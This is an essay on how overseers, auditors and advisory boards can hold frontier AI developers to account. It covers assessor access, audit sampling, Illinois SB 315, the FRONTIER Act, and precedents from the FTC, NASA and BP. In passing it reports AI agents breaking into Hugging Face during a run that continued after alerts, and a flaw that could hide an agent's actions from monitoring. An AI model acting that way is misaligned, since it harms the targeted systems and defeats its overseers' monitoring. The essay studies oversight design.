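The overseer may also have to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that somebody could exploit, but it is much harder to justify for a finding that a manager ignored an alert.

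### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of this criticism.

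OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Much of this is fair, since no law obliged OpenAI to invite anyone and a short pilot is a sensible way to test the arrangement. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why assessors need approval to talk to an employee when employees themselves presumably don't. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. On these terms OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, although it could still do so in later phases.

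Employee-like access would not be enough for a governance review, because most employees cannot read the board's papers and few can see who overruled whom on a risk decision. But an overseer checking whether warnings reach the leadership has little use for a model's source code. A better promise would be access to whatever the people who handled the incident could see and whatever reached the directors.

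Altman made OpenAI's pledge in response to Anthropic's. thezvi describes Anthropic's pledge as independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, which is broader than anything in OpenAI's agreements. But OpenAI's pledge sounded much the same until the assessors published their terms, so it is more useful to compare the contracts. Anthropic's contract would be clearly better than OpenAI's only if it let assessors read internal messages, approach any employee and publish findings about unreleased models.

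### Protecting what should stay secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders, but most of these reasons justify controlling how an overseer reads a record rather than withholding it.

**Model security.** A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without safeguards. Someone who learned how the monitoring works could also try to evade it. A secure room on the company's premises addresses most of these risks. METR and Redwood Research used such an arrangement in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on an OpenAI device that never left the building. The researchers could still read internal code, and they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's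 actions from the monitoring.

A governance overseer would rarely need material that dangerous. But the company should promise not to inspect the overseer's notes or searches on a borrowed device, since they could reveal who has spoken to the overseer.

**Trade secrets.** CNA reports that companies worry assessors could take their methods to a rival. A company can mask the details of a training method in an alert log and leave the times, names and decisions readable. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary seems risky for governance because it may leave out the sentence that matters. The American telecommunications agency NTIA cites a proposal from the research group GovAI for tiers of access based on trust, which would suit a long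 engagement where the overseer can earn wider access.

When a report is redacted, the company should not be the only one with the full version. In the July pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, but they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. No one beyond a committee of OpenAI's parent receives Transluce's full findings. Brundage and colleagues would publish a shortened version and give the complete one to the board, executives and in some cases regulators. Giving a regulator a confidential annex would let someone outside the organisation see the evidence, but the regulator should first check that public records law lets it keep the annex confidential.

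**Personal data.** Alert logs identify employees, and agents' transcripts may contain customers' messages. The overseer can replace names with job titles in its report and keep the list that matches them separately. It still needs the real names during the review to check, for example, whether the person who dismissed an alert in June also approved a restart in July.

**Legal privilege.** American courts generally protect confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, but not the underlying facts. OpenAI could withhold a lawyer's memo about 27 June, but it could not make the original alert log privileged by sending it to the lawyer. Interviews and analyses that lawyers commissioned after the break-in are harder to handle, because if OpenAI voluntarily showed them to an overseer, California or another plaintiff could argue that it had given up the protection.

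Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their federal supervisors without losing the right to withhold them from others. AI developers have no equivalent rule. Until they do, an overseer should conduct its own interviews, ask for the original records and require a list of every document the developer withholds as privileged.

### An access clause and a procedure for refusals

A settlement, regulatory order or contract could use terms like these:

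> (1) Within three working days of a request, the Company gives the Overseer any record of how it detected, reported or handled a safety incident, or of who decided to start, continue, stop or restart a run, including board and committee papers, risk decisions and overrides, alert logs, incident files and internal messages. (2) The Overseer may search the incident and messaging systems for the review period without naming documents in advance, and the Company preserves these records from the day it learns of an incident. (3) The Overseer may speak privately with any employee, contractor or director. The Company does not choose them, attend the conversations, ask what anyone said or punish anyone for taking part. (4) Where it needs to do so to understand an incident, the Overseer may examine any model, released or not, and its training records. It works in a secure room and takes away no weights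 or code. (5) The Overseer may publish its findings, including those about unreleased models. The Company may require it to remove only details that would help an attacker, trade secrets, personal data and privileged legal advice. The Overseer states what kind of material it removed and whether this affects a conclusion. (6) The regulator named in this agreement receives the complete report in a confidential annex, except for any privileged advice that the Company has withheld.

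A company will sometimes refuse a request anyway, so both sides should agree beforehand on what happens next:

1. Within two working days, the company states in writing which record it is withholding, on which of the grounds in paragraph 5, and what it offers instead, such as a masked copy.
2. If the overseer rejects the offer, a referee reads the record and decides within five working days. A regulator or court does this where one supervises the work. Otherwise both sides name a referee before the work starts. For legal advice, the referee sees only a description of the document unless the law protects a fuller disclosure.
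3. If the company defies the decision, the overseer informs the regulator the same day and lists the refusal in its public report.
4. The overseer treats any question that the missing record would have answered as open, and does not certify a repair that depends on the answer.

The fourth step gives the overseer some leverage even under a voluntary contract. If OpenAI withheld the messages from 27 June, for example, the overseer could still confirm that staff now have a rule for halting a run, but would not certify that the rule fixes what went wrong that day.

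## Auditing governance under a statutory duty

Even with full access to a company's records, an auditor needs to know what the audit is meant to test. A governance audit can test compliance, meaning whether the company followed its own rules; effectiveness, meaning whether its controls work; and adequacy, meaning whether the rules are good enough. A control is any rule, tool or check that should prevent a failure or catch it early.

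A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose OpenAI's only rule in June 2026 had required on-call staff to assess every security alert and advise on what to do. Staff did roughly that on 27 June, so a compliance audit would have gone well. An effectiveness audit would have had mixed results, since the alert reached people who recognised what the agents were doing but the run continued. Only an adequacy audit would have found the main weakness, that such a rule lets staff leave a dangerous run going without telling anyone senior. Published alone, the compliance result would have been accurate but given readers no reason to expect a break-in.

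### How an audit proceeds

The restart rule suggested for OpenAI would require an executive outside the research teams to read the responder's findings and approve each restart in writing.

The auditor first turns the rule into criteria that each restart can pass or fail. Whether an approval is in writing and who signed it are easier to check than whether the executive read the findings, so the auditor and the company might agree that the approval has to mention the main findings. They should settle this before anyone looks at the cases, because afterwards both sides will know which definition gives the better result.

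Next they set the scope, for example every restart between January and June, including those in runs of research models the company does not plan to release. A company can avoid a bad result most easily at this stage. An audit limited to released products would have missed most of what went wrong at OpenAI.

The auditor then takes a complete list of restarts from the software that assigns computer chips to training runs, which records every stop and start. For each restart, the auditor looks for a matching written approval. Starting from the file of approvals instead would miss any restart that nobody approved.

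The auditor tests both the design of the control and its use. To test the design, the auditor checks whether the rule would work if everyone followed it, or whether an engineer could avoid it by restarting the run under a new name. To test its use, the auditor examines real restarts. The auditor can also use a spare part of the cluster to try restarting a halted run without approval. The result is better evidence than a manager's assurance that the system would block the restart.

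American government auditors usually write up a finding in four parts: what the rule required, what happened, why it happened, and what harm it did or could have done. The reason it happened matters most for choosing a fix. Suppose 3 of 40 restarts had no approval, and all three took place at weekends, when no executive with the authority to approve them was on duty. The company would need a weekend rota, and a reminder to staff would achieve little.

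The company sees the draft and responds in writing. It may produce a missing approval from another system, in which case the auditor checks the document and reduces the count to two. For the remaining cases, the company states whether it accepts the finding and what it will do, and by when. The auditor prints the response beside the finding so readers can see any disagreement.

The auditor may conclude that the company complied, that it complied with named exceptions, that it did not comply, or that there is too little evidence to tell. How far readers can rely on that conclusion also depends on the level of assurance the auditor offers. "Reasonable assurance" is a high but not absolute level of confidence, based on substantial testing. "Limited assurance" means only that the auditor did less work and noticed nothing seriously wrong.

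### How many cases to check

A company may have thousands of alerts a year, so auditors usually test a sample. If a control fails in 5 per cent of cases, a randomly chosen case has a 95 per cent chance of showing no failure. The chance that 59 such cases all show no failure is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 0.05. The auditor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Rarer failures need far larger samples:

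| How often the control fails | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance of seeing one in 59 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

A sample of 59 with no failures supports the claim that the control fails less than about 5 per cent of the time. In a year with 2,000 alerts, it could still fail nearly 100 times.

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks cases at random from a complete list and that each case is independent of the others. If the company picks the cases, the percentages don't apply. Random selection doesn't help either if the list is incomplete. The OpenAI team that noticed agents online in late May may never have logged an alert, in which case no sample of alerts could include its warning. Failures also tend to cluster. If one night shift ignores everything from one training run, a sample of 59 alerts from other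 runs won't reveal the problem.

Sampling works least well for failures that are rare and serious. A company might have only 12 severe alerts in a year. A control that fails one time in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of handling all 12 correctly, and an alert it misses next year could be another break-in. The auditor should therefore examine every severe case, stage unannounced drills and investigate near misses. Because the auditor chose these cases for their severity, their failure rate is a poor guide to the rate for ordinary alerts, and the report should give the two results separately.

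### The FTC's assessments of Facebook

The closest precedent for this kind of audit at a technology company began in 2011, when the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. The FTC alleged, among other things, that when people limited their information to friends, outside apps used by those friends could still access it. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2012, required a privacy programme and an assessment by an independent professional every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

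Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its controls. In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to collect data from about 270,000 people who installed it and from their friends, up to 87 million people in all. He got the friends' data in much the way the FTC had complained about three years earlier. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. It removed the app and asked for the data to be deleted but did not notify the people affected. In its next assessment, covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were working. Most of the public heard about Cambridge Analytica in March 2018.

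PwC may have done what the order required. Facebook's management described the privacy programme and asserted that it was effective, and PwC tested that assertion against controls Facebook had listed. PwC's test could show whether those controls operated, but not whether they covered the largest risk, which was what app developers did with data once they had it. The FTC also received only the first assessment automatically and had to request later ones.

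In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by failing to vet apps properly and by enforcing its rules less strictly against developers it profited from. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stronger order, which a federal court approved in 2020. The new assessor had to gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently rather than rely mainly on management's assertions. The FTC could now remove the assessor as well as approve its appointment. The assessor reported every quarter to a new privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers had to certify compliance, and risked personal penalties if they certified falsely.

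In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had breached this order too. It cited gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in the privacy programme. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and of giving some app developers more access to user data than it had promised. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of under-18s, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. Meta called this a political stunt and went to court to stop the proceeding. Judges refused to halt it in 2023 and 2024, but by early 2025 the FTC had still not imposed the changes.

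The 2023 allegations remain contested, and some concern conduct from before the new order took effect. They still suggest that an assessor who must test independently will report more problems than one who starts from management's assertions. They also show how slowly a regulator may act on what an assessor finds. A law on AI audits could avoid the worst mistake of 2017 by also requiring the auditor to list every serious incident the company knew of during the period and explain why the controls had not stopped it.

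### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. According to the law firm Hunton, it is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Laws in California and New York rely mainly on developers' own disclosures, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

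The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. The audit duty applies to developers of these models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must also publish a safety framework that sets out their own rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to them.

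From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting the revenue test if that is later, the developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers:

- the framework's required contents, and whether the developer follows it
- public reports on new models
- regular summaries to the state of catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses internally
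- a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The last item is useful because an auditor could compare a company's public account of an incident with its logs. OpenAI's first statement about the July break-in would have been worth checking this way. The required audit doesn't cover incident reports to the state or protections for whistleblowers, because they are in other sections of the statute.

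The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has named senior staff to carry out its rules and given them enough power to do so. This assessment is the most useful part of the law for governance, because an auditor could use it to report that on-call staff had nobody to call who could stop a run.

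The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. The Illinois Act can therefore cover research models that the EU's AI Act may exclude. But the Illinois Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a developer could argue that a routine network alert is too minor to fall under its framework.

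The Illinois General Assembly did not require auditors to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough. A developer could therefore write that staff "respond to alerts as appropriate" and comply with almost any response. The penalties could encourage vague wording, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework and vague commitments are harder to break.

The developer chooses its auditor, who does not need a licence. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The text does not mention interviews, which could be a serious gap.

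Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. These officials can request access to the report, but that version is also redacted. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. An official who sees only the justification will still struggle to tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

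Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties that apply to audits. The emergency management agency can impose separate fines, but only over a yearly registration statement and fee. The penalty for skipping an audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Since every covered company has revenue above $500 million, the first penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and a thorough audit could easily cost more. Developers will probably comply anyway, because a refusal would be public and hard to defend, but the penalty gives them little reason to pay for more than a superficial audit.

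### The FRONTIER Act and the California bills

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced a federal audit bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of review.

The bill's audit of large developers copies much of the Illinois audit but tests only compliance with the framework. The bill explicitly gives the auditor access to staff and systems. A developer counts as large if, over 36 months, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.

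Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, a judgement Illinois does not require.

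The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to state how it will make the recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether this is enough. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether a company had made a correction. This would give American officials a power much like the British power to require a section 166 report.

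The bill's standard for adequacy is very hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, and even more easily about how many medical discoveries would outweigh that risk.

Under the bill, a company that denies access or skips a required report faces penalties of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. But the bill does not clearly penalise a company that answers on time and then declines to make a correction, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend work on the model.

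Fathom, an advocacy group, supports the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could improve methods, but because companies still choose their verifiers, verifiers might also compete to be lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. The U.S. House bill counters this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, but it means a careless verifier risks losing almost nothing except its licence.

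OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has endorsed a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican sponsor, says the bill would set a national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. As introduced, it would override state laws that impose new audit duties on AI developers, according to BillTrack50. Illinois's audit requirement might therefore be overridden before the first audit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the lead Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed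 to the changes.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but President Trump still encourages companies to regulate themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed different responses to the shortage of trustworthy auditors. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get a stronger defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have encouraged certification without requiring it, but a company that mainly wants legal protection has good reason to look for the easiest certifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Enrolment alone would not show that an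 auditor is competent, but this scheme would still suit Illinois, where no public body tracks who does the audits or whether anyone has complained about them.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to pay for a broad yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, from handling complaints to assessing and reducing risks such as harm to children. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. Unlike Illinois, the Union then gives the company a month to adopt a report that sets out how it will make those changes, or explains why it won't and what it will do instead.

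Companies published the first of these audits in late 2024, and many of the largest services received negative overall opinions. One failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, and auditors often found that a company with a negative opinion had met most of its duties. The separate conclusion on each duty is therefore much more informative.

Vaguely worded duties were harder to audit. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, and some auditors judged compliance with such duties against definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied. Some also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, but it left readers without an outside opinion where they most needed one.

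| Audit | What the auditor judges | Who may do it | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance, plus internal controls | Anyone competent without a financial tie | The state and the public, both with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Compliance with the framework, plus internal controls | Much the same as Illinois | Federal officials and the public, with redactions |
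| FRONTIER Act, verification | Adequacy | A licensed verifier | The company and the Under Secretary in full; the public with redactions |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Compliance, including whether measures against risks are effective | An independent, expert organisation | EU and national regulators; the public with redactions |
| FTC's 2012 Facebook order | Whether privacy controls worked | A professional the FTC approved | Facebook, and the FTC on request after the first |
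| FTC's 2019 settlement | Whether the privacy programme worked, from the assessor's own tests | An assessor the FTC could also remove | A committee of Facebook's board and the FTC |

### Auditing without settled standards

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that SB 315 would require auditors to make subjective judgements without standards to guide them. The Act does require "generally accepted auditing standards", but these govern how an auditor plans the work and collects evidence, not how soon a company should halt a run or how many people should be able to stop it.

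The Daily Herald reports that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, defended the law at its signing by comparing AI to cars, electricity and air travel. He argued that governments made these trustworthy with safeguards instead of banning them or leaving them alone. This is a fair argument for regulating AI, but it does not answer TechNet's objection, because air travel has detailed technical rules that an inspector can apply to an aircraft, and frontier AI has hardly any.

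The proposed FRONTIER Act offers a better answer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and verifiers would submit their methods for approval before getting a licence. This would give auditors common criteria, but six months is very little time to write them, and rushed requirements might be as vague as the frameworks they are supposed to improve.

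The strength of TechNet's objection depends on what the auditor has to judge. It is weak for compliance with an exact rule, such as a 30-minute limit for halting a run. It is somewhat stronger for effectiveness, because people can disagree about whether a drill was realistic, and very strong for adequacy. SB 315, the Illinois law TechNet was objecting to, mostly doesn't require auditors to judge adequacy, so the objection applies better to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. When Illinois auditors do have to make subjective judgments, it will often be because a developer worded its own framework vaguely, which the developer can fix with clearer wording.

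Waiting for complete standards would also have drawbacks. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, argues that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Her organisation has a stake in the answer, but financial auditing also developed partly through practice. American securities laws began requiring audited accounts in 1933, and the accounting profession tightened its procedures in 1939 after auditors missed a huge fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. Legislators can reasonably start before the standards are complete, but they should expect some early audits to miss problems.

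In the meantime, an auditor should give a firm conclusion only where the criterion is clear enough that another auditor would probably agree. If a developer promises an "appropriate" response in its framework, the auditor can report what staff did in each case and state that the promise is too vague to test. The auditor should report judgements about adequacy separately, with the reasons and any disagreement within the audit team. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must report every year on any changes the Act needs, and by then auditors may be able to tell it which promises they could not test.

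## Setting up an advisory board that is heard

An advisory board suits decisions for which an auditor has no settled criteria, but the company can ignore its advice. Whether managers listen depends partly on how good the advice is and partly on what consequences they face for ignoring it.

### Asking, publishing and getting an answer

A board that cannot give orders can still ask questions, and a refusal to answer can be informative. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, sent Meta 46 questions while considering the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Meta declined to answer seven and answered two only in part, including questions about how its features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The board reported this in its decision, so readers knew what it had been unable to consider.

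A board can also make its findings public. In February 2020 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel disclosed at a public meeting that Boeing's Starliner capsule had suffered a second serious software fault on its test flight two months earlier. Engineers had fixed the fault while the capsule was in orbit, but the public had not heard about it. NASA and Boeing held a press call the next day.

A "comply or explain" rule can also require the organisation either to follow each of the board's recommendations or to publish its reasons for not doing so. A British code of corporate governance made this approach popular in 1992. It lets the organisation reject bad advice openly, which is better than accepting the advice and quietly dropping it. The published reasons also give directors, regulators and journalists a specific argument to challenge.

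### What the founding document should settle

An advisory board's founding document is hardest to cancel when it is a statute. A private developer should use a contract or settlement that runs for a fixed period, because a company's own announcement is the easiest to cancel. The document should list the questions the board must answer and let the board add others, because the people who write the list may not know where the next problem is.

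The board should include both people who have run dangerous operations and people who understand the technology. Fixed terms that end in different years stop the company from replacing most of a board that criticizes it at once. Part-time members need a few full-time staff who answer to the chair and a budget for commissioning their own tests, or they will mostly read what managers choose to send them. The board could get access to records through the clause suggested earlier for an overseer.

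The board should be able to publish without the company's consent, apart from narrow redactions, and dissenting members should be able to publish separately. The company should then have perhaps 60 days to accept or refuse each recommendation in writing, give its reasons and name the person who decided.

Few boards have had all of this:

| Board | Who set it up | Members | Resources and access | Right to publish | Duty to answer |
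|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Congress, 1967 | NASA's head appoints up to nine, for six years | NASA's money and staff; visits to its centres and contractors | Yes, with a yearly report to Congress | None in its statute |
| Return to Flight Task Group | NASA's head, 2003 | Chosen by NASA; served until 2005 | NASA's files, engineers and design reviews | Yes | None, though NASA had promised to carry out the recommendations |
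| Baker Panel | BP, at a federal agency's urging, 2005 | Chosen by BP; served until 2007 | BP's money; its refineries and their staff | Yes | BP's promise, followed by yearly outside checks |
| DeepMind Health reviewers | DeepMind, 2016 | Chosen by DeepMind | Unpaid, with a budget for outside tests | Yes | None |
| Google's AI council | Google, 2019 | Chosen by Google | Four meetings planned | Google planned to publish a summary | None |
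| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, by charter and trust | Three-year terms; Meta helped choose the first members | Its own staff, paid by the trust; information that Meta supplies | Yes | A public reply within 60 days |

### NASA's permanent panel

A fire killed three astronauts in their Apollo capsule during a ground test in January 1967. Later that year, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel by statute, so NASA could not abolish it. But NASA controlled much of how the panel worked. The agency's head appointed the members, and an internal instruction, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (1967), set out the panel's procedures, organisation and support.

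The panel could not make NASA act on its warnings. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently been its chair, told Congress that he had never been as concerned about the shuttle's safety. His main concerns were underfunding and postponed upgrades, and he did not predict the foam strike that destroyed Columbia ten months later. By the time of the accident, NASA had replaced five of the panel's nine members. Some of those replaced later said the agency had wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it had wanted new expertise.

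The Columbia investigators judged NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel ineffective, and in September 2003 all 11 of its members and consultants resigned. Its chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that this would leave NASA and Congress free to "revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission", SpaceNews reported. NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, then appointed nine new members. According to Flight International, none had ever worked for NASA, and the new panel could set its own agenda. Starting again interrupted the panel's reporting. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports* shows that the panel had reported every year since 1971 but issued no annual report for 2003.

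A December 2005 law requires the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA's head. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* lists what Congress wanted the panel to examine, including whether the agency was complying with the Columbia recommendations and how NASA's management and culture affected safety. NASA's head still appoints the members, but their advice now also goes to the legislators who decide NASA's budget.

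### Twelve recommendations out of fifteen

In June 2003 O'Keefe appointed two veteran astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to lead the Return to Flight Task Group, a temporary group with a narrower job. It would check whether NASA had carried out the 15 recommendations that the Columbia investigators wanted completed before the next shuttle launch.

The Return to Flight Task Group's method would suit most boards that follow up on recommendations. Its *Assessment of the CAIB Recommendations* shows that members copied out the original wording of each recommendation and wrote down what they took it to require. They then examined the file NASA had submitted and asked for more when they needed it. They also visited sites and sat in on design reviews. Finally, they recorded a dated verdict of "met" or "not met".

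The group's written interpretation changed what NASA had to do. The investigators had asked NASA to "initiate an aggressive program" to eliminate all debris from the external fuel tank, and NASA could have met the literal wording by starting a programme. The group instead required NASA to eliminate every source of debris that might critically damage the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carries the crew. This was more lenient than requiring NASA to eliminate all debris, but it meant the group judged NASA by results.

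In June 2005 the group found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three concerned the kind of damage that had destroyed Columbia. The tank could still shed dangerous debris, NASA had not hardened the orbiter enough against impacts, and astronauts had no dependable way to repair the heat shield in orbit. The hardening fell short partly because NASA dropped its long-term plan after the President decided to retire the shuttle by 2010.

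NASA flew anyway, after analysing the remaining debris risk and formally accepting it. Days before the group's final meeting, engineers still couldn't precisely describe the threat from ice on the tank, but senior managers agreed that the risk was acceptable, according to Spaceflight Now. The group did not claim a veto. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005) states that the group "can not, and will not" determine whether the next flight is safe, because that is NASA's responsibility.

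When Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off the tank but missed the orbiter. The foam came from a ramp that NASA had largely left in place because it considered the ramp's flight history satisfactory. NASA removed these ramps and did not launch another shuttle for nearly a year. The group had been right that the tank was still dangerous, and NASA had launched with that verdict already public. The decision to launch may still have been defensible, because nobody knew how to stop the tank from shedding debris altogether and the crew had new equipment for inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

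Seven of the Return to Flight Task Group's 26 members thought that a list of 12 passes and three failures gave too favourable an impression. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) added observations about NASA's leadership, which were outside the group's explicit charter. They described a meeting in February 2005 at which a senior manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody contradicted him. When it became clear that NASA would not finish the repair kit in time, managers declared that the next flight did not require it. Space Daily quoted the seven members' complaint about a "cycle of smugness substituting for knowledge".

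Crippen and colleagues also criticised NASA for being too obedient. O'Keefe had promised to carry out the recommendations exactly as written before engineers had assessed whether this was possible. They thought the promise may have been a mistake, because NASA could then only fail publicly or lower its standards. They would have preferred NASA to weigh each recommendation against the other risks it knew about. A comply-or-explain rule with a realistic deadline would allow this and require NASA to publish its reasons.

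### BP and the expert who stayed five years

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates such accidents but cannot fine anyone or order repairs. In August it urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at the company's five American refineries. BP agreed and chose James Baker, a former Secretary of State, as chair. The other ten members included a refinery workers' union official and an admiral who had run the navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

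In January 2007, the Baker Panel reported that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as evidence that its plants were safe from fires and explosions. But a refinery can prevent most slips and falls while its pressure valves corrode. One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on how BP was carrying out the others. BP appointed Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel, and he reported until 2012.

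Few advisory panels arrange for anyone to follow up on their advice for so long. Wilson knew exactly what the panel had meant, but this also made him a poor judge of whether its advice was wrong. He had access to the refineries but could not penalise BP.

The results were mixed. Wilson reported progress but also some late work. In October 2009, more than two years into his term, the federal workplace safety agency proposed fines of $87 million over Texas City, mostly for hazards that it said BP had agreed to fix after the explosion but had not. BP contested this but paid $50.6 million the next year to settle that part of the case. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's offshore wells were outside the scope of both the panel and Wilson, so it would be unfair to blame either for the disaster.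 But the disaster suggests that a company can carry out a panel's advice in one division without learning much from it elsewhere.

### Three boards at technology companies

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health business in 2016. The business was handling records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust. The nine reviewers were unpaid, but they had a budget to hire security testers and published two annual reports. In their second report, published in June 2018, they asked DeepMind to make its business model clearer and warned about the power its parent might gain over health services. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the team behind its main health app would move to Google, and the panel ended.

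The reviewers had a decent budget and could publish, but their mandate covered a business unit that the owner could reorganise. An AI developer could similarly move a research project to a team outside the advisory board's mandate. The board's founding document should therefore tie the mandate to an activity, such as training models above a certain size, so that it applies whichever team does the work.

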